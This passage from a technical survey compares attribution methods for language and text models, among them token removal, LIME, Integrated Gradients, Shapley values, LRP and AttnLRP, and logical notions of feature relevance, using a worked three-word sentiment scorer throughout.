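Different ways of removing a word can give different effects, all of them correct. Suppose the three-word scorer rates "a superb and enjoyable film" at 1.5. Deleting or masking "superb" lowers the score to 0.5, a removal effect of 1. Replacing it with "brilliant", which fits the sentence just as well, leaves the score unchanged, so the effect is 0. Now suppose the rest of the sentence implies a 40% chance that the missing word is "superb" or "brilliant" and a 60% chance that it is a word the scorer doesn't register. The average score is then 0.9 and the removal effect is 0.6.

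One can draw a random replacement either from words that fit the rest of the text or independently of the rest. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) cites an argument from the theory of causality for the independent draw. According to this argument, removing a feature should break its connection with the remaining features. Words that fit the context preserve part of that connection, as "brilliant" does in the example. But an independent draw will often produce nonsense such as "a Tuesday and enjoyable film".

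Some researchers combine several ways of removing a token instead of choosing one. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) uses deletion, blocked attention and mask tokens, and averages all results over the three. Averaging makes the results depend less on the quirks of one procedure, but it hides where the procedures disagree and makes it unclear what the average measures.

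### The problem of damaged inputs

The best-known objection to removal, which also applies to baselines, is that the target may fall because the input is strange rather than because an important word is missing. Bastings and Filippova raise it, as does *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), which warns of scores that depend on "impossible and/or nonsensical inputs".

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this version of the objection is too weak. For a given trained model, there is no doubt that replacing certain tokens caused the drop. What the model would have done if such inputs had been normal in its training is a question about a different model.

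They offer a stronger version. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model has learned from its data. A model might be trained to rate the sentiment of single words, and its rating of a word explained by replacing that word with a mask token, which gives the score f(word) − f(mask). The mask never appeared in the sentiment training, so f(mask) depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights. Two training runs could produce models that rate every real word identically but differ on the mask. A mildly positive word might then get a positive score in one model and a negative score in the other, even though both models learned the same things about words.

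One reply is to choose the substitute that disturbs the model least. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on two classification tasks. They then removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens in five different ways, so any difference in accuracy must come from the method of removal. Accuracy was highest with blocked attention and mask tokens. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. For RoBERTa on the same task, it was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention.

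Averaging over likely words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is surprising, since filled-in sentences should look the most like real text. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of how familiar the inputs are, but accuracy may also fall because the filled-in words have meanings of their own. If a filled-in word makes a sentence call the film "dull", the model may make a wrong prediction even though the sentence resembles those it was trained on. So the result is weak evidence that likely words make an input less familiar.

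Hase and colleagues' solution is to train the model on damaged inputs too. They add a second copy of each training text, with the same label but most of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Accuracy on damaged texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between ways of removing tokens almost vanished.

Comparing the retrained models with ordinary ones suggests how large the problem can be. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues used a random search to find the words whose removal would lower the model's confidence most. Confidence fell by an average of 55.8 points in the ordinary models and 31.6 points in the retrained ones. Unfamiliar inputs may not account for the whole gap, because the retrained models were also trained to answer from fragments and may use the words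 differently. Retraining works well for developers who are still training a classifier, but not for someone who wants to explain a finished model, because it would replace that model with one that may behave differently.

### Replacing tokens in generated text

For generative models, recent methods tend to put other words in the token's place. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, explain one generated token at a time. Their method starts with random scores for all earlier tokens, and then repeats four steps:

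1. Choose 30% of the earlier tokens at random.
2. Replace them with words that another language model, RoBERTa, predicts for those positions.
3. Measure how far the probability of the generated token falls.
4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens if the probability fell, and lower the scores of the others. If the probability rose, do the reverse.

The loop ends when the generated token is still among the model's three most likely choices after the method replaces all of the lowest-scoring 70% of the tokens. Because each round replaces several tokens, the method can detect redundant words that single removals miss.

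However, Zhao and Shan pass the totals through a softmax, which makes every score positive and the sum equal to 1, so the final scores are not removal effects. Suppose all tokens start with equal scores and the first round lowers the probability by 0.5. According to their formulas, each replaced token then has nine times the score of each token that stayed. This ratio is useful for ranking tokens, but it can't be read as a loss of probability. Also, if the generated token is so easy to predict that the stopping test succeeds at the outset, the algorithm as written returns the random starting scores.

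*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids both the random start and the second model. It scores a prompt token by comparing the probability of the model's response with and without knowledge of that token:

A = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown) ]

Since any token v in the vocabulary could fill the unknown position, the denominator is an average:

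P(response | token unknown) = sum over all v of P(response | prompt with v) × P(v | rest of the prompt)

A generative model supplies the first factor directly. The second is harder to compute, because the model predicts a token only from the tokens before it, while the rest of the prompt also includes the tokens after it. But by Bayes' rule, the weight of v is proportional to the probability of v given the earlier tokens, times the probability of the later tokens given v and the earlier tokens, and the model can compute both.

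Suppose the response has a probability of 0.6 with the original token and 0.1 with the only plausible alternative. If both tokens fit the prompt equally well, the average probability is 0.35 and the score is log(0.6/0.35), or about 0.54. If the rest of the prompt makes the original token 95% likely, the average is 0.575 and the score is only about 0.04. Swapping the two tokens has the same effect in both cases, but the second score is lower because the original token adds less to what the rest of the prompt already implies.

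Under this formula, a score can never exceed −log P(token | rest of the prompt). If the rest of the prompt gives a token a probability of 95%, that token cannot score above about 0.05, even if the response depends on it completely. In a question about Albert Einstein, "Albert" and "Einstein" may each make the other almost certain, so both could score near zero. This is reasonable if importance means new information, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which words the model uses.

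A negative score means that the response would be more likely, on average, if the token were unknown. In one test, a prompt began with "Passage", which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct splits into two tokens. The second, "age", had a negative score, and the model assigned a higher probability to "entence", as if the prompt had started with "Sentence". When the researchers changed the word to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer. The score helped them find a better prompt, but a single case is little evidence of how often this works.

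The paper describes its score as parameter-free, and there are no settings to adjust. But averaging over the vocabulary is still a choice of baseline, and the weights come from the model under study. Two models that respond to a prompt in the same way can give different scores because they assign different probabilities to tokens within the prompt. The method is also slow because it tries every token of the vocabulary at every position, so the researchers suggest using only the most probable tokens. They tested eight models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts, so there is no evidence yet for large models or long texts.

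### LIME: a linear fit over many removals

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, take the removal of several words at once as their starting point. Their method, LIME, fits a linear formula to the model's results on many damaged copies of a text:

f ≈ b + w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + ... + wₙ·xₙ

Each x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficients w are the attribution scores, and the intercept b is the formula's prediction for an empty text. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the headers and are unrelated to religion.

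For the three-word example, there are only eight possible combinations of words, so one can fit the formula to all of them. With equal weights, the result is

f ≈ 0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3

The score for "superb" is 0.5 because f averages 1.25 over the four combinations that include it and 0.75 over the four that don't. The same is true of the other two words. For the review with all three words, the methods therefore give these results:

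| Quantity | "superb" | "brilliant" | "enjoyable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the full review | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Removal of one word | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unweighted linear fit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing "superb" and "brilliant" together lowers the score by 1.0, which is the sum of their coefficients in the linear fit. But removing just one of them doesn't change the score, while the fit predicts a drop of 0.5. The fit also predicts a score of 1.75 for the full review, whose actual score is 1.5. No linear formula can match all of these scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may fail if the model is far from linear even near the text being explained, and they suggest reporting how well the formula fits.

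*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the standard version of LIME for text, which makes 5,000 copies of the text. For each copy, it randomly picks how many distinct words to remove, and then which ones. Every occurrence of a chosen word is removed, so the score belongs to the word and not to any one token. LIME normally gives more weight to copies that keep more of the text. With the standard settings, a copy that has lost half its words has about half the weight of one that is almost complete.

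Mardaoui and Garreau proved that for simple models that only check whether certain words are present, LIME gives large scores to those words and small ones to the rest if it uses enough copies. This supports the method but doesn't settle how quickly a copy's weight should fall as more words are removed. In the three-word example, if nearly all the weight goes to the full review and the three copies with one word missing, the fit gives 0, 0 and 0.5, the same as single removal. Equal weights give 0.5 for every word. The setting that controls the weights, called the bandwidth, therefore changes what LIME's scores measure.

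The choice of bandwidth can change the sign of a score. For one review, Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the score of the word "came" at different bandwidths. It was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, a range that includes the standard setting of 0.25. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

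## Relevance as a share of the output

For the review with all three words, the removal effects are 0, 0 and 0.5, which leaves 1 of the 1.5 points unaccounted for. Another family of methods starts from the total and divides it among the tokens, so that

a₁ + a₂ + ... + aₙ = f(text) − f(baseline)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It also goes by conservation, efficiency, local accuracy and summation-to-delta, though these terms don't mean quite the same thing. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the total is f(text), with no baseline subtracted, and every layer of the network has to preserve it. The three-word scorer gives 0 to a review with none of its words, so the total is 1.5 whether or not that baseline is subtracted.

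Because the scores add up, one can also read them as percentages of the output. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score, and unbonded pairs contributed −3%. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, for example to set an insurance premium, and not only to pick the top label.

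### From slopes to shares

The simplest way to estimate a token's share is gradient × input, which sums value × slope over the token's coordinates. In a linear model this gives exact shares. In other models it goes wrong because it assumes the slope at the actual text stays the same all the way down to zero. For the full review, the scores are 0, 0 and 0.5, which add up to 0.5 instead of 1.5.

Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at the text with the average slope on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the text x:

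IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average slope of f in coordinate i between x′ and x

In practice, one computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line and averages the results. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check the total every time.

With a baseline of zero, the values of all three words in the example rise together from 0 to 1 along the line. Halfway along, x1 + x2 reaches 1 and the capped part stops rising. The slopes for "superb" and "brilliant" are therefore each 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, averaging 0.5. The slope for "enjoyable" is 0.5 throughout. Each word gets 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

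Each small step along the line changes f by the sum, over all coordinates, of slope times movement. Integrated Gradients credits each coordinate with its own term at every step, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the credits add up to the whole change in f.

But this argument works for any path from the baseline to the text. A path that first raises "superb" from 0 to 1 and then raises "brilliant" gives "superb" 1 and "brilliant" 0, and the total is still correct. Sarpong and Commey conclude that attribution is "underdetermined without additional assumptions". Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs that have equal values and play the same role in the model.

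The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a review that already contains "brilliant", the total to divide is only 0.5, and the scores become 0, 0 and 0.5. "Superb" scores 0 because adding it to such a review does not change the output.

### Shapley values and the meaning of "absent"

The Shapley value doesn't use slopes. It adds the tokens one at a time in a random order, credits each with the change it causes, and averages over all orders. "Superb" adds 1 point if it comes before "brilliant" and 0 if it comes after, so its average is 0.5. "Brilliant" also gets 0.5, and so does "enjoyable", which always adds half a point. As a formula:

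φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of tokens in S, and the value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the tokens in S are present.

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable tokens get equal shares, a token that never changes v gets 0, and the shares for a sum of two payoffs are the sums of the shares for each. The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, breaks the payoff into terms that each pay out only when a certain group of tokens is complete. For words that are either present or absent, the scorer breaks down into

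f = x1 + x2 − x1·x2 + 0.5·x3

The conditions force each term to be split equally among the words in it. "Superb" gets 1 from its own term and −0.5 from the shared one.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree here, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), where the output is 1. Integrated Gradients assigns all of it to x1, because x1 is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value assigns 0.5 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

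The choice of value function can change a Shapley value just as much. Suppose that there is a fourth word, "delightful", which the scorer ignores. Half of all reviews contain both "enjoyable" and "delightful", and the other half contain neither, whatever other words they use. For a review with both words, the three value functions that Sarpong and Commey describe give these shares:

| Value function | What stands in for the absent words | "enjoyable" | "delightful" |
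|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference | A fixed baseline, here no word | 0.5 | 0 |
| Interventional | Whatever a random review has there | 0.25 | 0 |
| Conditional | Whatever a random review has there, among reviews that contain the words in S | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The conditional version gives "delightful" a share even though the model never uses it, because "enjoyable" is always present when "delightful" is. This is useful to someone who wants to know what a word indicates about the score, but it would mislead a developer looking for the words the model uses.

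According to Sarpong and Commey, experts disagree about which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional one for almost all purposes because the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for risk management because the interventional one evaluates the model on inputs that never occur, such as a review with only one of the two words. Both sides have a point because they are asking different questions. But no value function makes a share equivalent to logical relevance, which is a yes-or-no property and can conflict with Shapley values.

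Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of tokens, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 tokens. KernelSHAP, a popular approximation, fits a linear formula to damaged copies of the text, much as LIME does. It weights the copies so that a fit to all subsets gives exactly the Shapley values, and it requires the formula to match the model's output for the empty text and the full text. For the three-word example, KernelSHAP keeps the coefficients of 0.5 from the unweighted fit but lowers the intercept to 0, so the formula gives 1.5 for the full review, matching the model.

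### Layer-wise relevance propagation by hand

As LRP works back through the network, each unit passes its "relevance" R to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. The most common version, ε-LRP, uses this rule:

Rᵢ = sum over j of [ xᵢ·wᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) ] × Rⱼ, where zⱼ = (sum of all xᵢ·wᵢⱼ) + bⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of input i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j, and bⱼ is the unit's bias, which doesn't depend on the text. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.

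To apply the rule to the three-word example, one can write the scorer as a small network with two ReLU units, U and C:

f = U − C + 0.5·x3, with U = ReLU(x1 + x2) and C = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

C produces the cap by subtracting whatever exceeds 1. For the full review, U is 2 and C is 1.

1. The output has a relevance of 1.5. It passes 2 to U, −1 to C and 0.5 to "enjoyable".
2. U is the sum of 1 and 1, so it passes 1 to "superb" and 1 to "brilliant".
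3. C is the sum of 1, 1 and a bias of −1. It passes −1 to "superb", −1 to "brilliant" and +1 to the bias.
4. Added up, "superb" has 0, "brilliant" has 0, "enjoyable" has 0.5 and the bias has 1.

The total is 1.5, but two thirds of it belongs to a constant. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) follow the inventors of LRP in treating a bias as an extra input, so they regard its share as preserved. They also mention dividing that share equally among the real inputs. If the 1 point assigned to C's bias is split equally between "superb" and "brilliant", all three words score 0.5. If "enjoyable" also counts as an input to C, with a weight of zero, and gets an equal share, it scores 0.83 and the other two words score 0.33 each.

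So "enjoyable" either ranks first or ties with two other words, depending on which words get credit for the bias. The network and the total of 1.5 are the same in every case.

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT avoids this choice by propagating differences from a baseline. For each unit, it divides the change in output by the change in input. Between the empty review, which is the baseline, and the full one, U's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, a ratio of 1. C's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, a ratio of 0.5. "Superb" therefore gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The bias gets nothing because it is the same in both reviews.

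| Method | "superb" | "brilliant" | "enjoyable" | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| LRP, bias keeps its part | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| LRP, bias of C passed on to its two words | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1.5 |
| DeepLIFT, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1.5 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1.5 |

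### Two names for one number

Gradient × input and the first version of LRP give the words identical scores, as they must in any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. Ancona and colleagues proved this by showing that ε-LRP is a kind of gradient × input. The methods differ only at the nonlinear units, where the ordinary gradient uses the slope of the unit's output and LRP uses the ratio of output to input. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative.

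*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* describes gradient × input as a measure of "importance". In a ReLU network, a user of LRP would call the same number "relevance". LRP adds only an account of the share of the output attributed to the biases.

Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence for ReLU networks without biases. Ancona and colleagues' proof allows biases, as long as each bias keeps its share of the relevance. If LRP passes that share on to the words, the equivalence fails, as the table shows. Without biases, there is no such share to assign, so gradient × input adds up to the full output, and LRP also matches DeepLIFT with a zero baseline.

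With other nonlinear units, the two methods can give very different scores. A sigmoid unit, for instance, outputs about 0.5 when its input is near zero. At an input of 0.01, its slope is 0.25, but the ratio of output to input is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP fails to produce meaningful scores in such networks because it assigns nearly all the relevance to a few features.

The treatment of biases also bears on an older objection. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions, a condition they call implementation invariance, and that LRP violates it. Their example consists of these two networks, which compute the same function:

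- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

For x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, both networks output 1. If LRP leaves out the biases when dividing up the output, x1 and x2 get 1.5 and −0.5 in one network but 2 and −1 in the other. If the biases keep their share, x1 and x2 get 3 and −1 in both networks, and the bias gets −1. These scores must match because LRP then equals gradient × input, and the gradient depends only on the function. In ReLU networks, the objection therefore applies to versions of LRP that give the biases' share to the inputs.

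### Why the equivalence fails in transformers

Language models with the transformer architecture fall outside Ancona and colleagues' proof because their attention layers multiply two signals:

output = A·V, with A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d)

V contains a vector of information for each position. A contains the attention weights, which determine how much each of these vectors contributes to the output at each position. The model computes A from two other sets of vectors, Q and K, of length d. Both A and V depend on the text.

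Gradient × input counts a product twice. For 2 × 3 = 6, the gradients are 3 and 2, so each factor gets a score of 6 and the total is 12. DeepLIFT has trouble with products too, and Ancona and colleagues give an example in which its scores don't add up to the change in output.

The other obstacle is normalisation, which rescales the numbers at a position to a standard size. Doubling all of these numbers barely changes the layer's output. The sum of all gradient × input scores measures how the output responds when every input grows by the same percentage, so it is almost zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that a fraction ε / (ε + variance) of the total remains, where ε is a small constant in the layer. With a variance of 1 and the common value ε = 0.000001, that is one millionth. *HiLRP* (2026), which deals with image models, warns that a normalisation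 layer missed by its LRP rule corrupts the scores without an error message, so its software aborts if it finds one.

Many transformers also use smoother units than ReLUs, such as GELU. At an input of 1, GELU's slope is about 1.08, while its ratio of output to input is about 0.84. So gradient × input and LRP would differ even without attention and normalisation.

Ali and colleagues solve this by treating the attention weights, and the number by which each normalisation layer divides, as constants while computing the explanation. Attention then becomes a linear operation, and ordinary gradient × input on the altered network gives the LRP scores. Later papers call this method CP-LRP. Its drawback is that no relevance flows back through Q and K, so a word that affects the output only by directing attention to another word receives none.

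### AttnLRP and its standing in 2025 and 2026

Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to include this route. It differs from CP-LRP mainly in two rules:

- **Products.** Each factor gets half. For 2 × 3 = 6, both get 3, so the total stays at 6. In attention, half of the relevance goes to V and half to the attention weights.
- **Softmax.** The relevance of the attention weights continues to the scores from which the softmax computed them. A score x gets x·(R − s·T), where s is its attention weight, R is the relevance of that weight, and T is the total relevance of all the weights.

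The softmax rule doesn't preserve total relevance. If all the attention scores entering the softmax are zero, for example, the rule passes no relevance back to them. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax with all-zero inputs still produces an output, an even spread of attention. They treat this output as a hidden bias that absorbs the missing relevance.

Token scores from AttnLRP therefore need not add up to the logit. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, note that even ordinary LRP scores add up exactly only if all the model's biases are zero. Descriptions of the method are often less careful. For example, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) follows AttnLRP but describes relevance as "neither created nor destroyed" on its way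 to the input. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which studies why language models fail on realistic tasks, acknowledges that AttnLRP relaxes conservation but uses the method because it performs better in faithfulness tests.

In their own tests of AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens in order of score, once from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the area between the two curves of model confidence. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with LLaMA 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93, ahead of CP-LRP at 7.85, Integrated Gradients at 4.05 and gradient × input at 0.18. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, apart from numerical error, and AttnLRP does not, so a method did not need an exact total to do well on this test.

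*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raises a more serious problem. The scores from the product rule depend on the order of multiplication. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, the three factors get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. The paper also reports a test on a small attention network without a softmax, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The AttnLRP scores from the two orders of multiplication correlated at only 0.79, although the network's outputs were identical. This is a real defect in a score that is supposed to describe what a model computes, but how much it matters in practice is less clear, because an ordinary transformer has a softmax between the two products that prevents reordering.

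You and colleagues also compared both methods with the removal effects of single tokens in BERT, an older language model. On short film reviews, the average correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. You and colleagues treat removal effects as the ground truth, so they interpret low correlations as errors. But a share of the output and a removal effect are different quantities, and an equal split in the three-word example would also look wrong by this standard.

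Their other test supports this reading. They removed tokens one after another, as Achtibat and colleagues had done. On the short reviews, AttnLRP scored 0.83, CP-LRP 0.79 and the single removal effects 0.78. On the long reviews, they scored 6.36, 6.75 and 3.14 respectively. Scores that poorly match the effects of single removals can therefore be better at finding the words that matter together.

Researchers in 2026 use LRP for much more than heat maps, and they have not settled on one version. *HiLRP* uses the CP-LRP rule for attention. *CRANE* (2026) scores neurons to find those that serve a particular language. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends AttnLRP's product rule to the model's weights and uses the scores to guide further training. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) averages the absolute values of the scores over many inputs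 to estimate the average squared slope. It therefore uses shares of the output to estimate sensitivity, although shares and sensitivities can rank inputs in opposite orders.

Researchers also still disagree about which parts of the input should get a share. A transformer needs each token's position as well as its identity. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier versions of LRP for transformers violate conservation because they ignore this positional information. If position gets its own share, someone has to decide whether to add it to the token's score.

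### Whether a correct total makes a score relevant

Scores can add up to the output without showing what the output consists of. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, point out that there are infinitely many ways to divide one number among several features. For example, one could divide the 1.5 points in proportion to word length. "Superb" has six letters and the other two words have nine each, so the scores would be 0.375, 0.5625 and 0.5625. These add up to 1.5, but calculating them requires no information about the model except its output.

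Completeness is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a score to measure relevance. It isn't necessary because we can sensibly ask how removing a token changes the output, even though these effects don't add up to the total. Achtibat and colleagues accept that it isn't sufficient, noting that many divisions conserve the total. They also require a faithful division to approximate the original function as closely as possible.

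Deng and colleagues narrow down the possible divisions by approximating the model with a sum of simple terms. Each term is divided only among the features it contains, so a term with one feature goes entirely to that feature. This rules out the division by word length. In the three-word example, 0.5 points must go to "enjoyable" and the remaining point to "superb" and "brilliant". The pair could still get 0.5 each, or 1 and 0. Requiring equal treatment of equal inputs gives them 0.5 each, because the scorer treats the two words exactly alike. In a real language model, two words rarely play identical roles, so this condition will seldom determine the division by itself. Adding more conditions helps only to a limited extent, because some reasonable ones cannot all hold at once.

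A method can also assign part of the total to something other than the tokens, as LRP does with biases. ALTI-Logit, another method that Arras and colleagues examine, assigns a part to each of the model's feed-forward layers, which process every position separately. The shares add up to the total only if the layers are included. A heat map of the tokens alone therefore omits an amount that can vary between sentences.

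Finally, the total can be arbitrary. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. But it also adds 100 to the total divided among the tokens, which could greatly change a token's percentage. Arras and colleagues and *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* avoid this by dividing up the difference between two logits, such as those of a wrong answer and an alternative, so that the constant cancels out.

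## Relevance as a yes-or-no property

All the scores so far come in degrees, but two older uses of "relevant" treat relevance as a yes-or-no property. In feature selection, where researchers look for inputs that a learning algorithm can do without, relevance depends on what information a feature gives about the true label in the data. In logic-based explainability, it depends on which features guarantee a model's prediction. A word can be relevant in one sense and irrelevant in the other, and either classification can contradict an attribution score.

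### Strong and weak relevance

*Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) distinguished two grades of statistical relevance, and *Wrappers for Feature Subset Selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) developed the idea. Let Y be the true label, X the feature in question and S the set of all other features.

- X is strongly relevant if P(Y | X, S) differs from P(Y | S) for some combination of values that can occur.
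- X is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant, but P(Y | X, S′) differs from P(Y | S′) for some smaller set S′ of the other features.
- X is irrelevant if neither condition holds.

Dropping a strongly relevant feature always loses information about the label. A weakly relevant feature is informative too, but other features can replace it.

The definitions compare whole sets of features because of cases like the exclusive-or, where the label is 1 if exactly one of two features is 1. Suppose a dataset contains only the phrases "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", all equally common, and that "good" and "not bad" are positive. Knowing only whether "not" is present doesn't help predict the label, since half the phrases with "not" are positive and so are half of those without it. Knowing only the adjective doesn't help either. Together the two features determine the label, so both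 are strongly relevant, but a test that examined one feature at a time would discard them.

John and colleagues give an example with five yes-or-no features, x1 to x5, in which the label is the exclusive-or of x1 and x2. Feature x4 is always the opposite of x2, and x5 is always the opposite of x3. Feature x1 is strongly relevant, x2 and x4 are weakly relevant because each can replace the other, and x3 and x5 are irrelevant. They used the example to show that the definitions of relevance then in use gave unsatisfactory answers.

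In the three-word example, which words are relevant depends on how reviewers write. Suppose a review is truly positive exactly when it contains "superb" or "brilliant". If the three words occur independently, "superb" and "brilliant" are strongly relevant and "enjoyable" is irrelevant. If reviewers always use "superb" and "brilliant" together or not at all, both become weakly relevant. If "enjoyable" is more common in reviews that contain "superb", it becomes weakly relevant too. The scorer, its slopes and its removal effects are the same in all three cases.

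A feature's statistical relevance doesn't show whether a particular model uses it. Kohavi and John made a similar point with a feature that equals 1 in every example. The feature carries no information, so it is irrelevant, but a linear classifier that compares its weighted sum with zero may need it to shift the threshold.

### Minimal sufficient sets

The logical definition starts from one input and the model's prediction for it. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. A minimal sufficient set is also called an abductive explanation or, for yes-or-no classifiers, a prime implicant.

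Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give an example of a classifier with three yes-or-no features, x1, x2 and x3. It outputs x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 if x1 is 0.

- For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1. The minimal sufficient sets are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, so all three features are relevant and x2 is necessary.
- For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The only minimal sufficient set is {x1, x2}, so x3 is irrelevant.

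The classifier is the same both times, so logical relevance belongs to a single prediction, as an attribution score does.

A feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction. This gives logical relevance a practical meaning, because anyone who wants to alter a prediction with as few changes as possible never needs to change an irrelevant feature.

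For the review with all three words, "superb" alone guarantees the positive label, and so does "brilliant". Those two words are therefore relevant and "enjoyable" is not, which reverses the ranking by single removals:

| For the review with all three words | "superb" | "brilliant" | "enjoyable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one word on f | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removing one word on the class | 0 | 0 | 0 |
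| Shapley value for f, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value for the class, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logically relevant to the class | yes | yes | no |

When the target is the class, coded as 1 for a positive label and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values agree with logical relevance. Much of the apparent conflict over "enjoyable" comes from the choice of target, because the word adds half a point to f but never changes the label.

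The row of zeros for single removals shows that even "zero importance" has no agreed meaning. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) propose a test that penalises a method for each feature that scores zero although the model depends on it, or scores above or below zero although the model does not. They measure dependence by varying one feature while holding the others at their actual values. By this standard, all three words should score 0 for the class, so the Shapley values would fail on "superb" and "brilliant", the two words that should not score 0 by the logical standard.

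Missing words can be relevant too. A review that contains only "enjoyable" is negative, and its only minimal sufficient set consists of the absences of "superb" and "brilliant". A heat map can't show this because it marks only the words in the review. With a zero baseline, all the Shapley values for the class are 0, because this review and the empty one have the same label.

### The case against Shapley values

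The three-word scorer is too simple to show how far the two notions can diverge. "Enjoyable" never changes the label of any review, so an ordinary Shapley value with a zero baseline has to give it 0. The trouble begins when a feature matters for other inputs but not for the one at hand. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, built a general attack on Shapley values from such cases. Their argument has three premises:

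1. A sound measure of importance gives 0 to a feature that has no influence on the prediction, and ranks it below features that do have influence.
2. A feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set has no influence on the prediction.
3. For some classifiers, exact Shapley values rank such a feature above features that do belong to a minimal sufficient set.

They conclude that Shapley values can mislead people about importance, and that tools that approximate them, such as SHAP, are not guaranteed to avoid this.

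To support the first premise, Marques-Silva and Huang quote an influential 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko state that any feature with no influence on the prediction will be assigned a contribution of 0. For the second, they appeal partly to simplicity, since any sufficient reason that includes an irrelevant feature can be shortened. They also point out that once the features of any minimal sufficient set are fixed, an irrelevant feature can take any value without changing the prediction.

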